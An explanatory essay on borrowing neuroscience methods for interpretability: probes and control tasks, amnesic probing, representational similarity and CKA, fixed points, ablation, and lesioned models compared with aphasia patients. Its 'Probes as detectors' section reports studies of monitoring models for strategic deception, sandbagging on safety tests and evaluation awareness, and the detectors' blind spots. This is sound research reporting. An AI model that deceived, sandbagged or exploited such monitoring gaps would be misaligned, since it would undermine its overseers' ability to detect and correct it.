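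A missing correlation is weak evidence that the brain does not use the information. People recognise inanimate objects, even though no voxel predicted how fast. The test depends on one particular way of reading information out, which Grootswagers and colleagues say may be the wrong one. A correlation that does appear could come from something else, such as the shape of the objects. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) point out that earlier studies had not controlled for shape. Ritchie and Op de Beeck varied shape independently of animacy and still found a correlation.

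Researchers can test artificial networks more strictly because they choose what a network learns from. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the answer. They then trained probes to read tense from the networks' representations of other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 82.9% of the time when the same type of network had trained on sentences of mixed tense.

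Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When a network of the same type started with random embeddings and learned the ordinary task, the probe's accuracy for tense was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% for one that started with the pretrained embeddings. These were small networks that predate transformers, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But current models also learn from vast amounts of text before anyone trains them for a particular task, and a probe may be detecting information left over from that earlier training.

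### Control tasks and smaller probes

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Given enough examples, it could learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and would then need nothing from the network except the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe of the same design to predict it. The arbitrary labels have no connection with grammar, so the second probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

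$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes nouns from other words, and assigns each word a control label by tossing a coin. The figures in this example are invented.

| Probe | Nouns | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 65% | 27 points |
| Large, with a hidden layer | 95% | 91% | 4 points |

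If 90% of the words in the test text also occurred in the training text, a probe that had memorised every training word would score 95% on the control, with 90% from those words and 5% from guessing the rest. The large probe comes close to that limit, so it may have reached 95% on nouns largely by memorising words. The linear probe's score on nouns is better evidence about the layer, even though it is lower.

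Hewitt and Liang found a similar result with real data. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all the extra capacity went into memorising. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the control score fell to 80.6% while the real score barely changed, at 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably help.

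No rule determines how large a probe should be. A very small probe may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated form, and a large one may compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can easily game either measure alone.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks wrongly assume the network's activations cannot contain the random labels. The activations do contain the identity of the word, which determines its label. A probe that reads word identity well will therefore look unselective even if it accurately reads what the activations contain. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Hewitt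 and Liang had seen a similar problem with ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly more accurate probes than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points), perhaps because word identity is easier to read in the first layer. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same layer.

### Removing what the probe found

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a network may encode a property without using it, a distinction that Hu and colleagues include among their five principles of inference. The most direct test of use is to remove the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

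Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the direction the probe relied on. For a probe with a single weight vector $w$, the new activations are

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

With $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and activations of 5 and 0, deleting the direction leaves 3.2 and −2.4, so the probe's weighted sum becomes 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's last step, which predicts the word.

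Deleting any directions might make BERT's predictions worse, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
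| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect the starts of phrases well, yet deleting that information did not hurt performance. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, far more than the random deletion. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the property's importance, although six is a small number for such a test.

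They also conclude that grammatical relations matter for predicting words, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting as many at random did nearly as much damage. The researchers also gave the correct label back to the network as an extra input and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

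The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. It could in these tests, but in most of its training that word is hidden. With the word hidden, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts when it has to work out a hidden word. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a property that seems useless may survive in a form that later layers can still use.

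### Probes as detectors

Since 2025, AI developers and safety researchers have increasingly used probes to monitor language models. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Using a probe to detect something also assumes less than using it to explain how the model works. The probe can be a good detector even if the model does not use the information, as long as the signal is still there when the detector is needed. Held-out examples from the same dataset cannot show that the signal will persist under new conditions, so the important tests are those that change the conditions.

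Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. They report an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. This is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

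The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason it falls short is that false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive (an invented rate), a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested lie detectors, including probes, on tens of thousands of lies and honest answers from several models. The detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not recognise from the transcript alone, which are the cases where people most want to look inside the model.

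Probes that detect harmful requests have gone furthest into practical use. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. New probe designs helped with length, but the team also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The paper recommends combining probes with a language model that checks uncertain cases. Anthropic also combines probes with separate classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this system refuses only 0.05% of real traffic.

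Awareness of being tested is harder to establish. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B can separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. But test prompts also tend to differ in layout and wording, and a probe that detects only those differences would separate them just as well. Calling the probe's output "awareness" repeats the decoder's dictum, the assumption that a system represents whatever can be decoded from it.

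A control task can address this if the researcher builds it around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for a different question, with probes that predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by reading a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between state and label. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher probing for awareness of being tested could likewise shuffle the labels among prompts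 with the same layout. If every test prompt has one layout and every real prompt another, shuffling changes nothing, and the researcher has to write new prompts whose layout doesn't reveal the label.

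## Comparing patterns of activity and following them over time

A probe tests whether activity carries one chosen piece of information. Researchers can also compare the patterns of activity that different stimuli produce. Some pairs of patterns are more alike than others, and neuroscientists call this arrangement of similarities the representational geometry. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain scans from which researchers could decode the colour a person saw using activity in the primary visual cortex, but colours that look alike produced similar patterns only in V4, a later visual area.

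### Comparing systems without matching their parts

Comparing two brains neuron by neuron requires knowing which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other, and this is usually unknown. Comparing a brain with an artificial network is even harder. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method that doesn't require this matching. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, calculates how much each system's activity patterns differ between every pair of stimuli, and correlates the two sets of differences.

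Suppose that a brain region with two voxels and a network layer with three units respond to three pictures as follows.

| Picture | Region | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Dog | 1, 4 | 4, 5, 1 |
| Car | 5, 4 | 4, 5, 13 |

The straight-line distance between the region's patterns for cat and car is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The other distances are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Distance in region | Distance in layer |
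|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 12 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 13 |

The two columns of distances have a correlation of 0.92. The calculation never paired a voxel with a unit, and the two systems have different numbers of parts. Reordering the layer's units would not change any of its distances.

Researchers often measure the distance between two patterns as one minus their correlation, which ignores how active the region is overall. To find out whether a match could be due to chance, they shuffle the names of the stimuli in one system many times and count how often the shuffled version matches at least as well. Three pictures have only six orderings, so even a perfect match would turn up by chance one time in six.

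Real studies use many more stimuli. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compares computational models with a high-level visual area on 96 pictures, which make 4,560 pairs. Models trained on labelled pictures matched the area better than models trained without labels. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* uses 118 pictures and calculates one matrix for each layer of a network and one for each millisecond of a magnetic recording of the brain. The order of the layers roughly matched the order in which the brain processed the pictures.

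### Centered kernel alignment

AI researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, ranks it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They name representational similarity analysis as an inspiration, but the formula came from machine learning, and its linear form is the same as a statistic from 1976.

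Let $X$ hold one system's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Let $Y$ do the same for the other system. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA is related to the older method through the matrix $XX^{\top}$, which contains the dot product of the patterns for every pair of stimuli. Kornblith and his co-authors show that the numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, whereas representational similarity analysis usually correlates two tables of distances. For the three pictures above, CKA is 0.96.

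Earlier comparisons of networks had used canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by any reversible linear transformation of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to all layers that have at least as many units as there are stimuli and whose patterns are linearly independent, so it cannot be used to compare them.

They also proposed a test. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than the fourth. Among ten small image networks, CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the variants of canonical correlation analysis. CKA's advantage was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

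CKA also revealed a fault in one network design. When the researchers repeated the network's layers eight times, more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### When the scores mislead

CKA gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. In the example, the layer's third unit rises to 13 for the car and accounts for 89% of the numerator. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in the next-to-last layer of their networks. The layer had 64 units, but two networks agreed mainly in about ten dimensions, and the pictures came from ten classes. A high score may therefore show that both networks separate the classes, but little about what else they compute.

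Large variance is also a poor guide to importance. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and others trained networks to report both a simple and a complicated property of the same input. The networks reported both accurately, but the simple property accounted for far more of the variance in their activity. Two networks could therefore look alike because they share a simple property, even if they differ in every complicated one.

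A single stimulus can have the same effect. Suppose 99 pictures evoke unrelated patterns in two systems, while the hundredth makes both respond a thousand times as strongly. That one picture then determines nearly all of both similarity matrices, and CKA comes out close to 1. In 2022 Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith found that long runs of layers in large image networks looked identical because of small groups of pictures with features such as a shared background colour. MohammadReza Davari and others showed that year that they could substantially change a network's CKA scores without changing its behaviour much.

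The number of stimuli matters too. For two layers of $p$ units each, whose activity is random and independent, the expected score on $n$ stimuli is roughly

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

The biased estimate of centered kernel alignment between two unrelated layers of 1,000 units is 0.91 with 100 stimuli and 0.09 with 10,000. Brain recordings often have far more voxels than stimuli, so the bias is severe in them. An unbiased estimator exists, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues for using it when comparing brains with networks.

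Corrections of this kind don't help if the stimuli are badly chosen. If one system separates animals from vehicles and another separates curved outlines from straight ones, the two produce identical matrices when every animal in the test set is curved and every vehicle is angular. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, examines how confounded stimuli can lead to high scores for systems that represent different things. Adding round cars and angular animals would distinguish the two systems, but the researcher would first have to suspect that outline shape was a confound.

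### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each pair, they listed the nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The lists overlapped more for better language models.

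The overlap reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. Chance would give about 0.01 with a thousand items and ten neighbours each. The models therefore clearly had something in common, but most of the neighbours differed. Huh and his co-authors left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

They also used a version of CKA restricted to pairs of stimuli that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both systems. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula. Two models can score well on this measure and still differ in how they arrange large groups of stimuli relative to one another.

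How similar two models appear also depends on the choice of pictures. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on others. Similarity was more consistent among models trained on pictures without labels than among models trained to classify pictures or match them with text. A claim of convergence based on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

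Some evidence for convergence does not depend on a similarity score. In 2025 Rishi Jha and others built a program that translates one text model's embeddings into another's without training on any matched pairs. This works only if the two spaces have a similar shape, because the program has no other information for matching them. However, the models had all learned from text, much of it probably similar, so the result is stronger evidence for convergence within one kind of data than for a shared model of the world.

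In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić tested whether chance could explain the evidence for the hypothesis. They shuffled the stimuli, recalculated the scores, and found that wider and deeper networks scored higher even when no real correspondence remained. The formula above explains the effect of width. Depth also raises the score, because the reported score is often the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. After Gröger and his co-authors corrected for both effects, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim, that large models increasingly agree on which items are similar, better than it supports the original one.

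### Activity as a path

The comparisons so far treat each stimulus as one point. But many tasks take time, and during them a population's activity traces a path through a space with one dimension per neuron.

The path often stays within a small part of that space. If the firing rates of a hundred neurons are all mixtures of two underlying signals, every point on the path lies on a plane, and two numbers describe each point as well as a hundred. The path can also lie on a curved line or surface. Neurons that track which way an animal's head is facing produce activity that lies on a ring, because turning through a full circle brings the pattern back to where it started. Neuroscientists call such a line or surface a neural manifold.

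An experiment with few conditions can reveal only a few dimensions of neural activity, even if that activity might have more in a richer task. An essay in The Transmitter warns that treating dimensionality as a complete measure of a neural computation may hinder progress in understanding the brain.

A description in terms of paths becomes an explanation if it includes the rule that moves the activity along. In a recurrent network with constant input, the state $h$ at one step determines the state at the next:

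$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$$

A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the rule leaves unchanged, so $F(h^*) = h^*$. It is an attractor if nearby states move towards it.

A single unit that feeds back to itself can illustrate both. Suppose its state follows $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Zero is a fixed point, but a state of 0.1 moves away from it, to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles near 0.96. A state of −0.1 settles near −0.96. These two end points are attractors, and the unit can store a yes-or-no answer by resting at one of them. The slope of the function at a fixed point determines whether nearby states move away or return. At zero the slope is 2, so small deviations double with each step, while at 0.96 it is about 0.17, so they shrink.

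With hundreds of units, nobody can find the fixed points by inspection. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a procedure for this in 2013. It minimises the speed at which the state would change,

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h) - h\|^2$$

starting from many states that the network visits while doing its task. Where $q$ reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. Where it reaches a very small value, the state is a slow point, which can matter just as much if the task is short. The researcher then approximates the rule around each point by a matrix, the counterpart of the slope in the example. Directions with eigenvalues larger than 1 in size lead away from the point, and those with smaller ones lead back.

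Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network that had to store the latest value, plus or minus one, of each of three inputs. The three stored values have eight possible combinations, and the network had an attractor for each, arranged like the corners of a cube. Between the attractors were saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along others. An input pushes the state past a saddle point, and the state then moves to the next corner. This explains how the network stores values and updates them, which a list of what each unit responds to would not.

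Fixed points come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, and Sussillo and Barak developed the procedure on artificial networks, which neuroscientists were using as models of the brain, so this isn't a simple case of transfer from neuroscience to AI. Sussillo has also worked in both fields. The Transmitter lists him as a research scientist at Meta Reality Labs and an adjunct professor at Stanford, and includes a study of the prefrontal cortex among his papers. That study, also from 2013, trained a recurrent network on a monkey's task and used the network's fixed points to suggest how the cortex picks out relevant information despite the mixed selectivity of its neurons.

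Fixed points also show where similarity scores can mislead. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares recurrent networks of several designs on three tasks, including a memory task like the one above. Both CKA and a form of canonical correlation analysis grouped the networks by design, as if each design had its own solution. Yet the arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them was often the same across designs. The scores reflected differences in geometry that mattered little to the computation. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) cites this work as a reason to distrust low CKA scores between layers of different types.

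### Language models as moving systems

Recurrent networks were once widely used for language processing, and fixed-point analysis suited them. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and others studied networks that had learned to judge whether a review was favourable. They found a line of nearly fixed points. Each positive word moved the network's state one way along the line and each negative word moved it the other way. The state stayed put between these words, so its position served as a running total of the review's sentiment.

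Transformers have no single state of this kind. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, a recurrent network must compress all earlier words into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas attention gives a transformer direct access to them. A researcher who wants to follow a path must therefore first decide what counts as a time step. If each block is one step, the rule that updates the state changes at every step because each block has its own weights, and the next block may change a state that the previous one left unchanged. If each token is one step, the state includes what the model has stored about all earlier tokens, so it grows with the text.

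In 2025, Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts followed the residual stream from block to block and found that, reduced to a few dimensions, it takes a curved path, with behaviour resembling an attractor in the lower layers. It can only resemble one, because each block applies a different rule, and a sequence of different rules has no fixed points in the strict sense.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, instead treats the text as the state. When a model repeatedly paraphrases its own paraphrase of a sentence, it tends to settle into alternating between two versions. This is a true dynamical system, since the same rule applies at every step, but the finding is about the model's outputs and doesn't show which internal computation produces the cycle.

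In its original form, fixed-point analysis applies more directly to models that use the same block repeatedly before producing each token than to ordinary transformers. Jonas Geiping and others trained one such model with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. For many tokens its state settled at a fixed point, while for others, including some numbers in arithmetic problems, it followed an orbit. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, from 2026, reports that in many such models each layer in the loop approaches its own fixed point, so the state keeps repeating the same cycle. If developers adopt this design widely, fixed-point analysis will become more useful.

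### Curved structures in ordinary transformers

The parallel with neuroscience has produced clearer results for manifolds, which can be described without reference to time. Joshua Engels and others found in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle suits calculations with days because adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day, whereas a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. When the researchers moved the activations to another position on the circle, the models' answers to questions about dates tended to change to match.

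In the largest study of this kind, published in October 2025, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines whether the next word fits when it continues a text with lines of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that winds through a handful of dimensions. Some attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two align when the end of the line is near.

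A sparse autoencoder breaks the same curve into many features, each active for a certain range of counts. Gurnee and his co-authors compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The curve and the features are both accurate descriptions, but a researcher who saw only the list of features could miss that they form a continuous scale and that the model computes by rotating it.

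A curved plot alone is weak evidence for such a mechanism. Principal component analysis, the usual way of reducing activity to a few dimensions, tends to produce arcs and waves from any data that change smoothly, as Maxwell Shinn showed for neuroscience in 2023. A simplified description can also fit the inputs it came from but fail on new ones. Gurnee and colleagues therefore altered the activations within the curve's dimensions, and the line breaks moved. They also used their account to look for text that would cause the model to make mistakes. Inserting a pair of @ signs, which have a special role in some records of changes to computer code, disrupted the attention heads that count characters and the model's estimate of where the line should end.

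## Removing parts: from brain lesions to ablation

Changing a model's activations, as Gurnee and his co-authors did, gives stronger evidence than recording them. Neuroscience's oldest causal evidence is cruder and comes from people with brain damage. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood much of what people told him but could say little besides "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Ablating part of a network is similar, except that interpretability researchers can choose which part to ablate.

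### Dissociations

Neuroscientists still need this kind of evidence. Live Science's *New study rewrites the role of a major speech hub* describes a recent case in which researchers recorded from Wernicke's area, a region of the left temporal lobe, in 28 people with epilepsy. They found cells that fired about a quarter of a second before a person spoke. Those cells might have been preparing the word, or they might only have been firing while another part of the brain prepared it. So the researchers also studied hundreds of patients who were having brain tumours removed. Patients whose surgery had damaged Wernicke's area were much more likely to have trouble speaking afterwards.

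A deficit after damage is still ambiguous. Suppose a patient with damage to region A scores 30% on a test of speaking and 90% on a test of understanding. Region A may serve speech in particular, or speaking may be the harder task and the first to fail after damage anywhere. Now suppose a patient with damage to region B scores 95% on speaking and 40% on understanding. If speaking were always harder, damage that lowered understanding to 40% should have lowered speaking at least as far. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it rules out difficulty as the whole explanation. The textbook example pairs Broca's patient with the people Carl Wernicke described in 1874, who spoke fluently but understood little.

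A double dissociation does not prove that the brain has a separate module for each task. In 1993 David Plaut and Tim Shallice trained a small network to map written words to their meanings, then damaged it. The network had a direct route from letters to meaning and a "clean-up" loop that turned a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. Damage to the direct route hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop hurt concrete words more. Yet the network used both parts for both kinds of word. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up loop because their meanings had more features.

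Another drawback of strokes as experiments is that the damage follows the blood vessels, so neighbouring regions tend to die together. Strokes also cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Ablating an artificial network avoids both problems, but researchers first have to decide what "removing" a unit means.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Besides setting a unit's activation to zero, a researcher can replace it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or with its value on another input chosen at random (resampled ablation).

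These can give different answers about the same unit. Suppose a unit outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. A later part subtracts 10, then chooses "is" if the result is negative and "are" if it is positive. Singular and plural subjects are equally common.

| Replacement | Result after subtracting 10 | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 or +1 | Always right |
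| Zero | −10 | Always "is" |
| Mean (10) | 0 | No preference |
| Resampled (9 or 11) | −1 or +1 at random | Right half the time |

After zero ablation, a researcher who tested only singular sentences would find no damage. The later part also receives a value ten times as large as any it normally handles. If that value disrupts the rest of the network, the disruption is an off-target effect, meaning a change in behaviour caused by what the intervention does to the rest of the system, not by the loss of the part's function.

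Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the signal and removes only what varies with the input. But an average can be abnormal. If two units always show either (1, 0) or (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs. Resampling both units from one other input avoids this, but it gives the network information about the wrong sentence. Setting units to zero is closest to a brain lesion, because a dead neuron fires no spikes. But zero may be a very unusual value for a unit, whereas silence is normal for a neuron, so zero ablation is not necessarily the best choice for a network.

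In some experiments, the choice of replacement value makes little difference. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* whether they set connection weights to zero or to average values.

### Functional localizers

A researcher also has to decide which part to remove. Brain regions sit in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists often use a functional localizer, a test that finds a region by what it responds to rather than by its coordinates. In the localizer that Evelina Fedorenko and others published in 2010, people in an fMRI scanner read sentences and lists of made-up words. The voxels that respond more strongly to sentences make up each person's language network, which the researchers then study with other tasks.

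In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Schrimpf applied the same contrast to 18 language models. They ran sentences and lists of made-up words through each model and ranked its units with a t-test, which divides the difference between a unit's average responses to the two by the uncertainty in that difference. They called the top-ranked units language-selective and set them to zero. Removing 1% of a model's units or fewer caused drastic losses on language tests, while removing the same number of random units did not. The researchers also study the human language network, and they deliberately borrowed this method from that work, down to the type of stimuli.

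Ablating random units controls for the number removed, but the chosen units may still matter for reasons other than language. Language models contain a few units with far larger activations than the rest, and a random 1% will usually miss most of them. If the localizer selects them, zeroing them could disrupt everything downstream. Random units of similar average activation would be a stricter control. Showing a dissociation would also require finding an ability that survives the ablation, which is hard to test because the model receives every question as text. AlKhamissi and his co-authors also tried localizers for reasoning and social understanding, and found specialised units in some models but not in others.

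### Damaged language models and stroke patients

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful, ungrammatical phrases, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Clinicians have catalogued these errors in detail, so researchers can damage a language model, sort its errors the same way, and compare them with patients' errors. In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) disrupted a model's components to imitate aphasia and find out whether the components specialise in grammar or meaning. Larger studies followed in 2026, and they disagree.

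*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) proposes using patients' brain damage as an outside standard for judging what a model's parts do. The researchers started with data from stroke patients, 214 of whom had named pictures and 184 of whom had completed sentences. (The abstract gives 410, the size of the database.) They trained a regression to predict how much of each of 24 brain regions the stroke had destroyed from each patient's mix of errors. It explained at most 26% of the variation in any region. They then damaged one layer at a time of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts pictures, and gave it the same tests. They used the regression to predict a brain lesion from each damaged model's errors. Finally, they checked whether this predicted lesion looked more like the real lesions of the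 five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's than like those of five random patients.

It did in 67.1% of 1,987 picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, where chance would give about half. But the correlation with the real lesions rose by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

A deeper problem is that the comparison varied the patients but not the source of the errors. The regression had learned from these same patients which damage goes with which errors, so almost any realistic mix of errors would probably pass, even an invented one. The result is good evidence that patients with similar errors have similar damage, but much weaker evidence about the language model. Running invented error profiles through the same steps would show how much the model contributes.

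Some of the publicity claimed much more than this. *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026), a press release from the company Fridriksson heads, calls the method patented and says that "the AI failed like a human brain". Fridriksson is more careful in Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, which covers the version published in the journal Patterns. He points out that the patterns of failure correspond, not the structures.

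In July members of the same group tried to match individual patients. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA in 4,000 ways, varying the layer, the share of its units and the amount of noise, and repeated each with 50 random seeds. The damage multiplied each affected weight $w$ by a random factor:

$$w' = w(1+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

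With $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0, this noise reverses the sign of roughly 18% to 31% of the affected weights. Many connections then send the opposite signal, often a stronger one, whereas a stroke silences neurons.

For each of 278 patients, the researchers searched these runs for one with a similar number of correct answers and of each kind of error. They counted a category as matched if the difference was no larger than the same person might show between two attempts at the test. They matched at least six of the seven categories for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%. The exception was formal errors, which are real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat". Patients averaged about 20 of these in 175 pictures, and the damaged model made far fewer.

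A search through so many runs will find many matches, although the researchers report that simulated baselines did not explain theirs. When they restricted the noise to units that a localizer for the naming task had selected, the share of good matches changed by about one percentage point. This small change is weak evidence about what those units do, because a search can compensate for different units by choosing a different layer or noise level.

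The totals can also match even if patients and the model struggle with different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tested for this in November with 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts by the model. For each of eight response categories, they correlated how often patients gave that kind of response to each picture with how often the model did. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 for six categories, but did not differ significantly from zero for formal errors (0.11) or for neologisms, invented words unrelated in sound to the target (0.08).

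The researchers argue that this is to be expected, because people choose a word and then assemble its sounds, while the model has no stage for sounds. This is a clever use of dissociation, since the model lacks the part by design and nobody has to remove it. But the result was only partly predicted in advance. The July study had already shown that formal errors were rare in the model, and the paper lists two of the six matching categories as ambiguous beforehand. Common words may also survive damage better in people and in models for unrelated reasons, which would produce some correlation by itself. Excluding failures to respond, the model's most frequent error for a picture was never the patients' most frequent one.

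The November result also undercuts a claim from February. Fridriksson and colleagues had reported that when sound errors dominated in the damaged model, the predicted lesions fell more on the dorsal stream, the brain's pathway from speech sounds to articulation. They took this as a parallel with how the brain organises language. But if the model has no stage for sounds, its "sound errors" must arise some other way, and the predicted lesions fall more on the dorsal stream because the regression maps any error with that label there.

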